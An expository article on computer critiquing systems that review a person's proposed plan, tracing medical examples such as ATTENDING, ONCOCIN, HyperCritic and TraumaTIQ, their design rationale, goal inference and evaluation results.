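# Machine critics of human plans: computer systems that review what a person proposes

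## What is a machine critic, and how does it differ from a machine adviser?

A critiquing system, or critic, is a computer program that reviews a solution a person has proposed, such as a treatment plan, diagnosis, design or text. Most decision-support programs instead take in a problem and produce an answer, which the person accepts or rejects. Researchers in medicine and engineering began building critics in the 1980s as an alternative to these advice-giving programs, and critics were later built for kitchen design, software development, trauma care and blood banking.

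MYCIN was a machine adviser of the 1970s for physicians treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked questions about the patient and then named a treatment. In one answer, reproduced in MIT teaching slides, it recommended 563 mg of chloramphenicol every six hours for 14 days and commented that the physician should monitor the patient's white cell count. Suppose the physician has already chosen the same drug, dose and duration, and types that plan into a critic with the same medical knowledge. The critic doesn't need to name a drug, and might remark only that the plan doesn't provide for monitoring the white cell count. If the physician had chosen a different drug, the critic might point out one of its risks, mention an alternative, or make no comment.

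### Two inputs and one output

Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, define a critic as a program that takes a problem statement and the user's proposed solution, and critiques the user's judgment and knowledge in terms of what it finds wrong with that solution. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency, adopts the same scheme and treats the proposed solution as the distinctive input. A critic can also review a half-finished plan.

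Authors differ somewhat on what belongs in the review. Silverman and Wenig describe a review for errors. Hagglund's broader list, in *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (1993), includes suggested improvements, possible risks, and alternatives with their merits. Irandoust notes that design researchers tend to see the critic as looking for chances to improve the work, without implying that the designer has fallen short. These differences affect how one would measure success, because an experimenter can count the errors a critic catches, but it is much harder to score a remark that leads a designer to rethink a sound design.

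Silverman and Wenig also distinguish the critic from two related kinds of system. An expert system solves the problem itself, on behalf of a novice. An advisory system suggests a solution, which users may compare with their own. In the critics that Silverman and Wenig describe, the program does the comparing. A component called a difference analyser finds where the user's solution differs from the machine's, determines whether each difference is worth bothering the user about, and looks for the least disruptive way to explain it.

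Hagglund warns that a critic is typically harder to build than a conventional expert system for the same application, because it must be able to comment on many approaches to a problem and not only its own. Hagglund also holds that critics can be useful where the program cannot produce a full solution. The two claims fit different designs. In comparative critiquing, the program produces its own solution and examines how the proposal differs from it, so it needs everything an expert system needs and a good deal more. In analytical critiquing, the program checks the proposal directly against rules or constraints, which can require less. For example, JANUS, a kitchen design tool that Irandoust describes, flags undesirable spatial relationships between kitchen units, and it can be useful without finding every fault in the kitchen.

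### Expert systems and why they were brittle

An expert system stores its knowledge as facts and if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts. One of MYCIN's rules is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and lives without oxygen, then there is evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. A conclusion from one rule can serve as a premise for another. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives an example in which rule 1 leads from A to B and rule 2 leads from B to C, so a program that has A as data can conclude C. Reasoning from the data toward a conclusion is called forward chaining. MYCIN mostly chained backward. It started from the conclusion it had to establish, such as the identity of an organism, looked for rules that would establish it, and then looked for the facts those rules required,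 asking the physician questions along the way.

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN, when physicians used it as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and on a par with experts in bacterial diseases who had to perform the task in the same way. However, nobody had put it into routine use. Some specialists told McCarthy that it would need a way to keep up with new discoveries. Its builders had finished it before anyone understood Legionnaires' disease, and it returned "unrecognized response" when given the name of an unfamiliar bacterium. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it did not detect its own limits.

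McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually failed to detect when a problem fell outside it. In his example, MYCIN was given a patient with the cholera bacterium in the intestines and recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness or death, so it could not work out that the patient might die within two weeks.

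Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that expert systems had trouble with problems their builders had not foreseen. People cope with such problems better, they wrote, because when their specialist knowledge fails they fall back on more general knowledge, such as ordinary facts, common sense, and analogies from distant fields. Expert systems had no such knowledge, so Lenat and colleagues proposed building a very large store of everyday knowledge for them.

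The critic was a different response, which left the general knowledge with the person. In the cholera case, a physician who knows the disease would plan to give tetracycline and treat the diarrhea. An analytical critic with MYCIN's knowledge would have no rule about the diarrhea, so it would not comment on that part of the plan. A comparative critic might do slightly worse and flag the extra treatment as a departure from its own plan, but the treatment would still be in the physician's plan. If the physician forgot the diarrhea, however, a critic without the relevant rule would not catch the omission.

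It is also not obvious that the adviser does worse here. McCarthy expected the physician to know that the diarrhea needs treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it, in which case MYCIN's incomplete advice does no harm. Arguments about program design can't settle whether he was right, because that depends on whether seeing the machine's answer first makes people less likely to notice what is missing from it.

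### Four choices in the design

Critics and advisers differ in several ways, including who proposes the solution. A critic reviews what the person proposes, while in machine-first advice the machine shows its own solution before the person has committed to one. In partial automation, which lies between the two, the machine carries out some steps and the person completes and checks the rest.

Designers must also choose what knowledge to give the critic. It may have enough to solve the whole problem or only a few constraints, and it may or may not have information about the user's goals. Irandoust thinks any critic ideally needs at least limited knowledge of the user's intentions, since without it a program can comment only on features that all solutions share. Irandoust also finds partial knowledge of the problem less helpful in medical diagnosis than in design, where a program can check one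 constraint at a time.

Critics also differ in when they comment. A passive critic waits until the user asks for a review, whereas an active one monitors the work and comments unprompted, either during the work or only once the user has finished. Most early critics commented only at the end, and Silverman and Mezher (1992), in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, judged that this too often frustrated users.

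The last choice is who decides. Irandoust counts the transfer of control to the user among the features that set critics apart from other advisory systems. This seems to overstate the difference a little, because a physician using MYCIN also had the last word, and MYCIN could explain its reasoning for the physician to judge. The difference is in what the person has done before deciding. A physician who has written a plan has already examined the case and can weigh a criticism against her own reasons, while one looking at a finished recommendation may not have any yet.

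### The critic's relatives

A simple alarm responds to a state of the world, such as falling blood pressure, and requires no proposal from anyone. Some systems are borderline cases. Hagglund mentions HELP, a hospital system that monitored treatment decisions and issued an alert whenever it detected a contraindication (a fact about the patient that makes a treatment unsafe). Its designers did not think of it as a critic, but it was one by the two-input definition, because a contraindication depends on both the patient and the proposed treatment. Its range of comments was narrow.

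Tutors are even closer to critics, because they also examine a person's answer. Irandoust, following Silverman, says the two differ in their users and fields. A tutor corrects a student's use of new skills, usually in a narrow field where the builders can list every mistake the student might make. A critic reminds someone who is already competent of something they overlooked, in a field too open for any such list, and any learning is a by-product. One program can do both. When an expert neglects a fact or step they could use, Silverman and Wenig think criticism should be enough, but when the expert has never learned it, they recommend teaching it on the spot.

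Spelling checkers are the most familiar critics, and the sources disagree mildly about how to classify them. Silverman and Wenig count them as simple critics but not expert ones, because they look words up in a table and do not examine what the text means. Hagglund calls them "algorithmic" critics, as opposed to knowledge-based ones. A spelling checker also lacks most of the first input, since it has the letter but no information about what the writer wants the letter to accomplish.

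A human colleague who gives a second opinion has that sort of information or can ask for it. Irandoust describes a simulation in which Kuilboer and colleagues had human reviewers comment on general practitioners' handling of 87 patient visits, using only the limited data that a computer critic would have. The reviewers made 90 requests for further information, and the practitioners answered 64% of them. After seeing the answers, the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered 26%, and added 15 new ones. Kuilboer and colleagues took this as a sign that useful criticism is possible with limited data. Irandoust points out that this is weaker evidence for a program, because software may not extrapolate from partial information as easily as a physician does. On the other hand, the survey cites a view among design researchers that people may tolerate criticism from a computer more readily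 than from a colleague, because it stays private.

This literature also has a precedent for AI systems that critique another AI system's output. Hagglund describes programs that reason by having one part generate candidate solutions and a set of critics test them. These critics may work in exactly the same way as critics of human plans. But because no person has proposed anything, the questions about attention, reliance and skill studied in the rest of this subject arise only when a person has to judge the result.

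### Ways to go wrong

Research on how people use automated aids distinguishes two errors that the aid can induce. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong advice. A physician would make this error by prescribing tetracycline alone for cholera because MYCIN recommended it. An error of omission is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a physician who relies on a critic for reminders about white cell counts might forget the count for a drug the critic has no rule for, partly because it gave no reminder. To show that a critic caused an omission, an experimenter has to know how often people miss the same problem without a critic.

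Some papers use "errors of omission" and "errors of commission" differently. In Irandoust's description of AIDA, a critic that helps blood-bank staff identify antibodies, they are mistakes in the staff's own procedure, which the program checks for. When a person leaves out a check, "missed step" is a better term, whether or not a machine played a part.

A critic can also produce a false alarm, which is a criticism of a sound proposal. Comparative critics are especially prone to this in fields with several good answers, because a valid plan that differs from the machine's own looks like a mistake. Even a fairly accurate critic can produce many false alarms when its users are competent. Suppose that physicians submit 1,000 plans, of which 50 have a serious flaw, and that a critic flags nine in ten of the flawed plans and one in ten of the sound ones. It will issue 45 correct criticisms and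 95 false alarms, so about two in three criticisms will be mistaken. A false alarm takes time to review, and it may lead the physician to abandon a good plan, which is an error of commission. After enough false alarms, users may start to dismiss warnings unread, a habit known as alert fatigue.

A machine critic is useful if people make fewer errors with it than the same people do working alone, and if the gain justifies the interruptions. It is harder to compare a critic fairly with a program that gives its advice first or with partial automation, because both programs need the same knowledge and the most informative cases are the ones that knowledge doesn't cover. The blood-bank experiments came close to this design. It is still unclear whether proposing first preserves a person's skill over the years, and whether a person's proposal still contributes anything once the machine's own plan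 would usually be better.

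## Why did designers let the physician propose first?

ATTENDING, which reviewed plans for anesthesia, was the first program called a critiquing system. Its builder, Perry Miller, was a physician and an assistant professor of anesthesiology at Yale when he presented it to other anesthesiologists in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983). According to *Critiquing* (Gertner 1994), a dissertation proposal that reviews the early critics, Miller wanted to build consulting programs for fields in which competent doctors treat similar patients differently. An anesthetist may choose a technique because of her own experience with it, or because of something about the patient that is hard to put into rules. A program that returned a single plan could return a good one that was not the best for that anesthetist and patient.

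Anesthesia already had a program that gave advice. *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes a system by Harrison and Johnson with about a thousand rules. Most of the rules tied one fact about the patient to one recommendation, such as avoiding drugs that raise blood pressure. Recommendations could conflict, and the anesthetist usually had to reconcile them. The program worked as a list of reminders and took no account of the anesthetist's plan, so she had to work out for herself which reminders mattered.

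### A plan goes in and a discussion comes out

An anesthetist using ATTENDING picked items from menus to describe the patient's medical problems, the operation and her plan. The plan covered medication before surgery, induction (putting the patient to sleep), intubation (placing a breathing tube) and maintenance of anesthesia during the operation. The program compared this plan with other routes through a network of possible techniques, then assembled a discussion in English prose.

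In the example that Rennels and Miller give, the patient has severe asthma and may have a low volume of blood, and the anesthetist proposes to induce anesthesia with thiopental. According to ATTENDING's discussion, thiopental could cause spasm of the airways because of the asthma, and a dangerous fall in blood pressure if blood volume is low. The discussion then presents ketamine as an alternative because it supports blood pressure and widens the airways. The anesthetist makes the final choice.

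This comes close to a recommendation. The paragraph on induction gives two risks of thiopental, two advantages of ketamine and no risks of ketamine, so the anesthetist can easily tell which drug the program's rules favor. Unlike machine-first advice, it addresses the drug she chose, and she reads it after choosing thiopental. Miller's arguments for the design mostly depend on whether that difference affects the quality of her decision, which is an empirical question.

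### Social, medical and medicolegal reasons

In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) objected that programs that simulate a physician's decision-making in effect try to tell physicians how to practice medicine. He claimed that a critic had potential social, medical and medicolegal advantages over such programs.

The social advantage concerned how doctors would react. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, list barriers that earlier writers had noted: designers tended to build inconvenient systems that didn't respond to physicians' needs, the benefits might not justify the costs, and physicians saw formal decision aids as a threat to their jobs and professional stature. A critic mainly addresses the threat to stature. It has no obvious effect on cost, and it may be less convenient than an adviser because the physician has to enter a plan as well as the facts of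 the case.

Miller's longer paper on the system, *ATTENDING* (1983), claimed only that the approach "may prove more acceptable clinically". To test this, a hospital could give two groups of physicians programs with the same medical knowledge, one acting as a critic and the other as an adviser, and count how often each group still consulted its program after several months. Miller could not report such figures by 1988, when he and Rennels wrote that none of the systems in their review was in clinical operation. Gertner still put acceptability first among the advantages of critics in 1994, but her source for the list was Miller's book *Expert Critiquing Systems* (1986), not an experiment. One of her supporting points, that a critic is less intrusive because it comments only on significant problems, doesn't describe ATTENDING very well, since its discussions also confirmed the decisions it found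 acceptable.

Miller's medical argument, according to Gertner, was that medicine often has no single correct plan. If so, when several experienced anesthetists plan the same cases and other experts judge which plans are sound, an adviser's single plan should conflict with many of the sound ones, while a good critic should object to few of them. Miller and his colleagues took up part of this. In *Optimizing Radiologic Workup*, which Miller coauthored, Swett, Rothschild and colleagues (1989) mention a separate study to estimate how often local experts disagreed, and an experimental system that could present more than one school of thought. They also thought that a program that did not take a stand would be of limited use. A critic that takes a stand will sometimes object to a plan another expert would defend, so allowing for variation in practice reduces false alarms but does not eliminate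 them.

Variation in practice also doesn't explain every difference between a physician's plan and a program's. Gertner reports a study of TraumAID, a program that plans the initial care of patients with severe injuries. Expert judges rated the actual care as unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, and the program's plans as unacceptable in 4. Common faults in the physicians' care included risky diagnostic procedures without good justification and delays in urgent treatment. The comparison probably favors the program, because only the physicians had to carry out their plans. Still, it suggests that a critic in this field would have real errors to catch.

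The medicolegal reason is the least developed. Swett and colleagues expected legal and regulatory problems as computers took a more active part in care, and thought a critic might minimize them. They argued that a critic explains itself like a medical textbook, so the physician can make an informed decision, and that the program takes no action of its own. But an adviser that explains its recommendation is also like a textbook, and the physician can reject its advice. Any legal advantage specific to critics presumably comes from the plan having been the physician's from the start. A written critique could also hurt the physician legally, as evidence that they ignored a warning. Researchers could show mock jurors the same case with a critic and with an adviser, and ask whom they hold responsible. Swett and colleagues cite no such experiment and no court ruling.

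### The complaint about ONCOCIN

ONCOCIN, built at Stanford, began as an adviser and later became a critic. It helped oncologists apply chemotherapy protocols, detailed written procedures for treating particular cancers. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe published an account of how to adapt such a program to critique its users' plans. According to Gertner, oncologists testing the program had to justify their reasoning each time they wanted to depart from its recommendation, and they disliked this a good deal. The developers therefore had the physician enter her plan first. ONCOCIN still worked out its own plan, but held it back until it could compare the two. It then listed the significant differences and let the physician choose which to have explained.

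This is better evidence for the social argument than Miller had, because it came from physicians using a program. But the oncologists were complaining about having to justify departures from the protocol, and the developers could have dropped that requirement while leaving the recommendation on the screen. The redesign dropped it and also made physicians produce a plan before seeing the program's. Separating the effects of these changes would require a third version of ONCOCIN that gave its advice first and let physicians override it without explanation. Gertner's summary mentions no such version and gives no figures for how much physicians used the program before and after the change.

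The third version might have done well. Much of the work in following a protocol is looking up what it requires for this patient at this visit, and a program that does this first saves the physician some labor. A critic makes the physician do that work and then checks it. The argument for having the physician propose first is stronger when a large part of the decision isn't in the protocol. Gertner also thought ONCOCIN's new procedure was somewhat awkward because the physician had to draw out the critique item by item, though she thought this might be acceptable in a consultation before treatment, but not in an emergency.

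### Incomplete knowledge and the last word

Other writers added a practical reason. Hagglund argued that because a critic can be useful with partial knowledge, its builders can start using it early, learn from its use and extend it, perhaps until it can solve problems on its own. An ordinary expert system has no practical use until its knowledge base is reasonably complete and its builders have validated it. A critic can also show users how reliable its comments are where its knowledge is incomplete.

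Gertner did not think this helped much in trauma care. Physicians treating an injury have guidelines and strategies to follow, and she concluded that their critic should contain, as nearly as possible, the best action for each situation and produce its own plan to compare with the physician's. The argument from incomplete knowledge is still worth testing in medicine, since even a thorough knowledge base has gaps. The blood-bank researchers later ran experiments that bear on it.

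The remaining reason is that the physician keeps control of the decision. Gertner feared that if a program seemed to give the right answer, some doctors would take its advice too literally, without evaluating it, and others would be frustrated when they kept disagreeing with it. Having the doctor propose first is supposed to help with both problems. Doctors also have the last word when the program proposes first, so any benefit would have to come from their having already made a plan. An experimenter could test this by planting wrong advice and counting how many final plans contain it when the doctor proposes first and when the program does.

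Keeping control with the physician is a disadvantage when the program plans better, as the TraumAID ratings suggest it sometimes does. Gertner answered that it is unreasonable to expect physicians to give up their own decision-making skills and follow a computer. She added that a critic is more efficient, since a physician whose plan is sound doesn't need to read the program's plan. Her efficiency argument assumes that the program can recognize a sound plan and avoid commenting on it.

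### From ventilators to X-ray orders

Miller later built critics for several other kinds of medical decision, partly to find out which fields suited the approach. HT-ATTENDING reviewed drug treatment for high blood pressure, a field with many drugs and rapidly changing knowledge. Gertner reports that Miller imagined it as a sort of electronic survey article that could show physicians how their treatment style fit with current thinking. This is a different service from catching errors, and it requires constant updates to the program's knowledge. The abstract of Miller's research grant, listed on the grants database Grantome, includes a plan to bring that knowledge up to date.

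VQ-ATTENDING reviewed proposed settings for patients on ventilators. In an example from Rennels and Miller, a patient with raised pressure inside the skull has very little oxygen in the blood. The physician proposes to leave the inhaled oxygen at 60% and slightly raise the pressure that the ventilator maintains in the lungs between breaths. The critique suggests trying pure oxygen first, at least until the patient is stable, because the extra lung pressure could make the pressure in the skull worse. It also warns that more than 60% oxygen can be toxic over a long period. The program first inferred the goals of treatment from the patient's condition and then examined how the plan served them. Rennels and Miller left open what the program should do if the physician had different goals.

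Two more systems dealt with diagnosis. PHEO-ATTENDING reviewed the tests physicians order when they suspect a rare tumor of the adrenal gland. ICON took a radiologist's findings from a chest X-ray and a proposed diagnosis, and discussed how well they fit and what further findings might help.

DxCON, a program described by Swett and colleagues, reviewed physicians' choice of scans for jaundice caused by a blocked bile duct. Physicians had at least ten ways to image the liver and bile ducts, and Swett and colleagues thought that many, unsure which to use and anxious to avoid delay, ordered more scans than they needed. In one case, a physician ordered an ultrasound for a 74-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain after her CT scan showed nothing remarkable. DxCON's critique said that ultrasound is usually the better first test, except in very obese patients, but would add nothing after the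 CT. It suggested a HIDA scan instead, which can detect an obstruction even when the ducts are not enlarged. DxCON could also comment on past mistakes so that the physician might avoid repeating them.

To make such programs easier to build, Miller wrote Essential-ATTENDING, a shell that supplied the parts common to many critics. Developers provided the medical knowledge for each new critic, and the shell included components for analyzing differences and generating prose. *Building an Expert Critiquing System* (Miller, 1986) reports that he refined the shell while building several critics, and that it could be used for patient management, test ordering and differential diagnosis. The paper also acknowledges that the shell suited only some of the fields where a critic might be wanted, though users could extend it. The group at Yale used it for DxCON. Even so, Swett and colleagues conceded that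 expert systems were difficult to build and therefore difficult to spread to new fields.

### What use the systems got

In 1983, the only practical use Miller reported for ATTENDING was experimental, in teaching anesthesia residents. This is a reasonable use because residents have to learn to make plans anyway, but it is little evidence of whether established physicians would accept a critic. In 1988, Rennels and Miller described ATTENDING and VQ-ATTENDING as research prototypes. HT-ATTENDING, PHEO-ATTENDING and ICON were also prototypes, and Swett and colleagues called DxCON developmental.

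Rennels and Miller did not regard the lack of clinical use as a failure. They described the work as exploratory programming, in which researchers build a partial solution to find out what the problems are. They listed problems such as connecting programs to real clinical data, fitting them to the demands of the clinic, and dealing with patients who have several diseases at once. This is a fair defense of the research, but Miller's predictions about acceptance and liability remained as untested as they were in 1983, because only clinical use could have confirmed them.

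ONCOCIN got further. According to another grant abstract on Grantome, it was in routine experimental use by oncologists in Stanford's clinic, but was limited in managing patients who responded to therapy in unexpected ways. The abstract describes ONCOCIN only as a program that gives advice on treatment, so it isn't evidence that oncologists accepted the critiquing version in particular.

Swett and colleagues conceded the most damaging weakness of the original design, which was that physicians had to decide to consult DxCON. It was therefore of no value to a physician who wrongly believed she knew which test to order. An adviser has the same weakness, but it is more serious for a critic, because physicians who are unsure may prefer to be given an answer, and those confident enough to have a plan may see no reason to submit it for review. Swett and colleagues suggested building the program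 into the hospital's information system, where it could silently monitor orders for scans and comment only when one looked inappropriate.

*Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes HyperCritic, a critic for general practitioners in the Netherlands treating high blood pressure. HyperCritic took all its data from the electronic records that the practitioners already kept and asked them nothing. This removed the extra typing and let the program find mistakes that the physician did not suspect. Gertner summarizes a comparison with eight physicians who reviewed the same records. HyperCritic made fewer comments than the physicians and missed several kinds of problem that they raised, but the criticisms it did make agreed fairly closely with theirs. This gives some support to Hagglund's claim that a critic can be useful with incomplete knowledge. The comparison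 did not test whether practitioners would change their treatment after reading the comments.

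## How does a critic work out what the person is trying to do?

HyperCritic did not ask practitioners questions, so it had to infer their intentions from their records. Every critic has some version of this problem, because the same order can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. A trauma physician might order a nasogastric aspiration, in which staff pass a tube through the patient's nose and draw off the stomach contents. She may want to rule out an injury to the esophagus, or to empty the stomach before a peritoneal lavage, a test in which staff wash fluid through the abdomen and look for blood. If nothing suggests an injured esophagus, the order is unnecessary as a test but may be sensible as preparation for the lavage.

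Gertner and Webber (1996), in *Reasoning about plans for effective communication of decision support*, argued that earlier medical critics objected to reasonable alternatives because they checked which actions were in the physician's plan but not why they were there. Gertner and Webber suggested that this might partly explain why a list of computer systems in routine clinical use included no critics. That is only a guess, and the early critics had other problems, such as relying on physicians to ask for a review.

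Knowing the goal also lets a critic propose a better way of reaching it. Gertner, Webber and Clarke, in *Upholding the Maxim of Relevance during Patient-Centered Activities*, describe a physician who orders a CT scan of the abdomen. Their program infers that she is looking for a fracture in the lower spine and suggests an X-ray from the side, which is cheaper and quicker. But if she wanted to see the kidneys, an X-ray would be a poor substitute.

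### Stating, recording or inferring the goal

The simplest method is to have the person state the goal. This should also be the most reliable method, but it takes time that a physician treating a gunshot wound doesn't have. The person may also have no definite goal. Gertner notes that trauma physicians order some broad tests without a specific injury in mind.

Sometimes the workspace contains part of the information needed, as when a design tool stores the designer's requirements or when blood-bank technologists mark their intermediate conclusions on the screen. Otherwise the program has to rely on goal inference, which means working out people's unstated intentions from their actions. Researchers call this "keyhole recognition" when the person makes no effort to be understood, as if the observer were watching through a keyhole. It is harder than interpreting a question, because people who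 ask questions usually try to make their purpose clear.

### HyperCritic and the practitioner's record

van der Lei started from what a human reviewer does. A physician who treats a patient forms a mental model of the case, and a colleague who reviews the treatment has to reconstruct that model, including what the physician was trying to achieve. The record helps because it contains two kinds of data. Some entries describe the patient, such as laboratory results, and others describe the physician's thinking, such as a treatment goal.

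HyperCritic worked from the patient data in the record system and from descriptions of treatment events. It kept its medical facts separate from its critiquing tasks, which covered preparation, selection, monitoring and response. For example, if the record showed that a practitioner had started a patient on a beta blocker for high blood pressure, preparation would cover the examinations due before starting the drug. Selection would cover whether the drug suited the patient, since beta blockers can provoke asthma. Monitoring would cover the checks due during treatment, and response would cover what the practitioner did if the drug failed or caused side effects. HyperCritic then produced written comments on any faults it found.

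Restricting the program to high blood pressure made the practitioner's goals easier to reconstruct, but some ambiguity remained. Physicians prescribe beta blockers for high blood pressure, but also for angina and to prevent migraine. If the practitioner prescribed one for migraine and did not record the reason, a critic could easily comment on her management of blood pressure when she was not trying to treat it.

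Van der Lei checked HyperCritic's comments against the majority opinion of eight physicians, so the comparison could not have exposed many misread intentions. If a record left out the practitioner's reason, neither the physicians nor the program had it, and they could agree on a mistaken criticism. The simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues is more informative, because the reviewers could revise their comments after hearing from the practitioners. The reviewers changed about a quarter of their comments, but the practitioners' answers supplied every sort of missing information, so misread intentions presumably account for only some of the changes.

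Another difficulty with using records is that people write them for other purposes. Van der Lei gives the example of researchers using billing data to study how common a disease is, who must consider how payment rules affected the diagnoses that physicians entered. He asked whether physicians might have to change how they keep records before a computer could review their care. That change would bring back some of the extra work that HyperCritic's design avoided.

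### TraumaTIQ and the physician's orders

TraumaTIQ is a critic built on TraumAID, the trauma-planning program whose plans expert judges had preferred to the actual care. Physicians in an early pilot study disliked having TraumAID's whole plan constantly on display. According to Gertner and colleagues, the plan mostly matched what the physicians already intended, which made it hard to see what deserved their attention. TraumaTIQ therefore waited for the physician's orders, which a nurse entered along with the patient's findings and test results. An order is a good moment to comment because the physician can still withdraw it. If the physician had not ordered something urgent after roughly a tenth of the time available for doing it safely, TraumaTIQ took this as a sign that she did not intend to.

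Many programs for inferring plans preferred the explanation with the fewest goals. In *A Bias Towards Relevance* (1996), Gertner and Webber argue that this preference is wrong for trauma care, where a patient may have several injuries and the physician's goals change as results arrive. A single X-ray can also serve several goals. Their program, TraumaTIQ, preferred goals that made sense for the patient at that moment.

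TraumAID's knowledge base linked each goal, such as diagnosing a kidney injury, to procedures that could achieve it, and each procedure to the actions it required. When a physician ordered an action, TraumaTIQ worked backward along these links, as Gertner and Webber describe:

1. It listed every chain that led from the action, through a procedure, to a goal.
2. It sorted the goals by relevance. The highest group contained goals that TraumAID was currently pursuing for the patient. Next came potentially relevant goals, which might follow from a current line of diagnosis. For example, if diagnosing a broken rib was relevant, treating one was potentially relevant. Below these were goals that had been relevant earlier, and then all the others.
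3. It kept the highest group that contained any goals. A potentially or previously relevant goal counted only if the action belonged to the preferred procedure for achieving it. If the only goals left were irrelevant, the program recorded the order without an explanation.
4. It ranked the procedures leading to the surviving goals. Procedures that the physician had ordered in full came first, followed by those she had ordered in part, those in TraumAID's own plan, and the rest. Again it kept only the highest group that contained any.
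5. It attributed all the remaining goals to the physician. If two goals were equally relevant and equally well supported, it kept both.

The algorithm interprets orders in the physician's favor because Gertner thought trained physicians were more likely to pursue the right goal in a poor way than to pursue the wrong goal. She also expected them to act sooner than TraumAID, on weaker evidence, which is why potentially relevant goals rank so high. The drawback is that a physician who orders the right test for the wrong reason will probably get no criticism. Gertner accepted this because the critic's job was to catch orders that would compromise the patient's care, but it would be less acceptable in a program for training residents.

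The method was fast, averaging 0.023 seconds of processor time per action on a workstation of the period, but it was poor at explaining orders that did not fit the situation. Gertner describes a physician who orders antibiotics and also has the patient immobilized, when the findings so far justify neither. In TraumAID's knowledge base, only one goal, treating a compound fracture of the vertebrae, calls for both. TraumaTIQ would miss the connection because Gertner had decided not to use computing time looking for one goal that would explain several unmotivated orders. The program would comment that the orders seemed unmotivated, and she expected physicians to withdraw them or supply the missing information.

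### One order with two possible goals

Nasogastric aspiration was a problem for TraumaTIQ because its knowledge base linked the procedure to a single goal, ruling out an injury to the esophagus. Suppose a physician orders the aspiration to prepare for a lavage in a patient who has a stab wound in the abdomen and no sign of an esophageal injury. The only chain that TraumaTIQ can find leads to an irrelevant goal. An early version of the algorithm had a special rule that attributed a goal to the physician, even an irrelevant one, if it was the only goal the program knew could lead to the action. The resulting critique would tell her that she had no reason to rule out an esophageal injury, which she wasn't trying to do.

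Suppose that the knowledge base also contains the goal of emptying the stomach before a lavage, and that the lavage is justified. The same order then serves a relevant goal, so the critic has no reason to object. If TraumAID finds the lavage unnecessary, the critic should comment on the lavage, not on the tube. TraumAID's designers did not think that the stomach had to be emptied first, so a critic that had identified the physician's goal might still call the aspiration superfluous, but its comment would address her actual reason.

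Gertner found the problem when she ran TraumaTIQ on 97 past cases and compared its comments with those of three trauma experts. TraumaTIQ often criticized the aspiration when no expert did. In one case, it criticized the physician for doing the aspiration, while two experts mistakenly complained that she had left it out. Gertner suggested adding the missing goals to the knowledge base, or lowering the cost TraumaTIQ assigned to the procedure so that an unnecessary aspiration would no longer trigger a comment.

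Gertner also considered replacing the relevance groups with probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given an order is proportional to the probability of the order given the goal, multiplied by the prior probability of the goal. She proposed basing the priors on how worthwhile TraumAID considered each goal. For example, a physician may order a chest X-ray to look for blood or for air around the lungs. If blood is three times as likely to be the concern, and physicians would order the X-ray equally often for either, the probability that the physician is looking for blood is 75%. This would improve on treating the two goals as equal, but computing such probabilities for a whole plan was too slow for an emergency. It also would not have fixed the aspiration case, since a goal missing from the knowledge base has a prior of zero and the only goal listed gets a probability of 100%.

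A critic can also ask the person. van Beek, Cohen and Schmidt (1993), in *From plan critiquing to clarification dialogue for cooperative response generation*, showed that a program doesn't always need to know which of several plans the person has. It can critique each possible plan and check whether they share the same fault. If the patient with the stab wound also has a fracture at the base of the skull, passing a tube through the nose is dangerous whatever the purpose, and the critic can warn the physician at once. If the comments would differ, as they do without the fracture, the program should ask. TraumaTIQ had no such step, and in an emergency even one question might be unwelcome.

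### How often did the inference go wrong?

The 97 cases contained 584 actions. Gertner and Webber report that 350 of them were part of TraumAID's own plan when the physician ordered them, and TraumaTIQ explained these by TraumAID's goals. Of the other 234, it could link 15 to a relevant goal that TraumAID would have pursued by a different procedure, and 69 to a potentially relevant goal. It failed to explain 148. (These figures leave two actions unaccounted for.)

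TraumaTIQ found a goal for about three-quarters of the actions, but not necessarily the right one. For the 350 actions in TraumAID's plan, it treated the physician's reasons as the same as TraumAID's. The case descriptions also included only actions that were in the knowledge base, so the program would probably have explained a smaller share of everything that happens in a trauma center. The 148 failures are hard to interpret because some were probably mistakes by physicians, since unjustified tests were among the common faults the judges had found, while others were sensible orders whose goals the designers had left out.

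Gertner could not calculate how often a wrong inference led to a wrong criticism, because the case records listed what physicians did but not why. She knew of no plan-recognition program that anyone had evaluated this way. Her comparison with the experts tested the whole critic rather than its plan recognition alone. TraumaTIQ made 48.3% of the comments that only one expert made, and 70.3% of those that at least two made. It missed eleven of the shared comments. Seven of those misses came from TraumAID's approach to diagnosis, which was more cautious than the experts', and not from misreading the physician's intentions.

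TraumaTIQ also made many comments that no expert made, but these can't all be counted as false alarms, because the experts were mainly rating the overall care and noted individual errors only sporadically. Some of the extra comments clearly resulted from gaps in the records. The case descriptions never reported whether anyone had asked about medication allergies, so TraumaTIQ repeatedly criticized physicians for skipping a step they may well have carried out. Gertner removed these comments before making the comparison.

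She planned to install the program in a trauma center and ask physicians about their goals immediately after each case, which would have supplied the missing data. *Exploiting multiple goals and intentions in decision support*, a later review of the project by Webber, Carberry and colleagues, still described TraumAID as a laboratory exercise. TraumAID depended on electronic record-keeping in the trauma center, so the obstacle was getting the physician's actions into the computer at all.

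### When a language model reads the notes

TraumaTIQ could use only orders and findings that the nurse entered in terms it recognized. A language model can also read ordinary prose. If a nurse writes that the team emptied the patient's stomach before a lavage, the model can get the purpose of the stomach tube directly from the note. A critic that can read such notes should need to guess at purposes less often.

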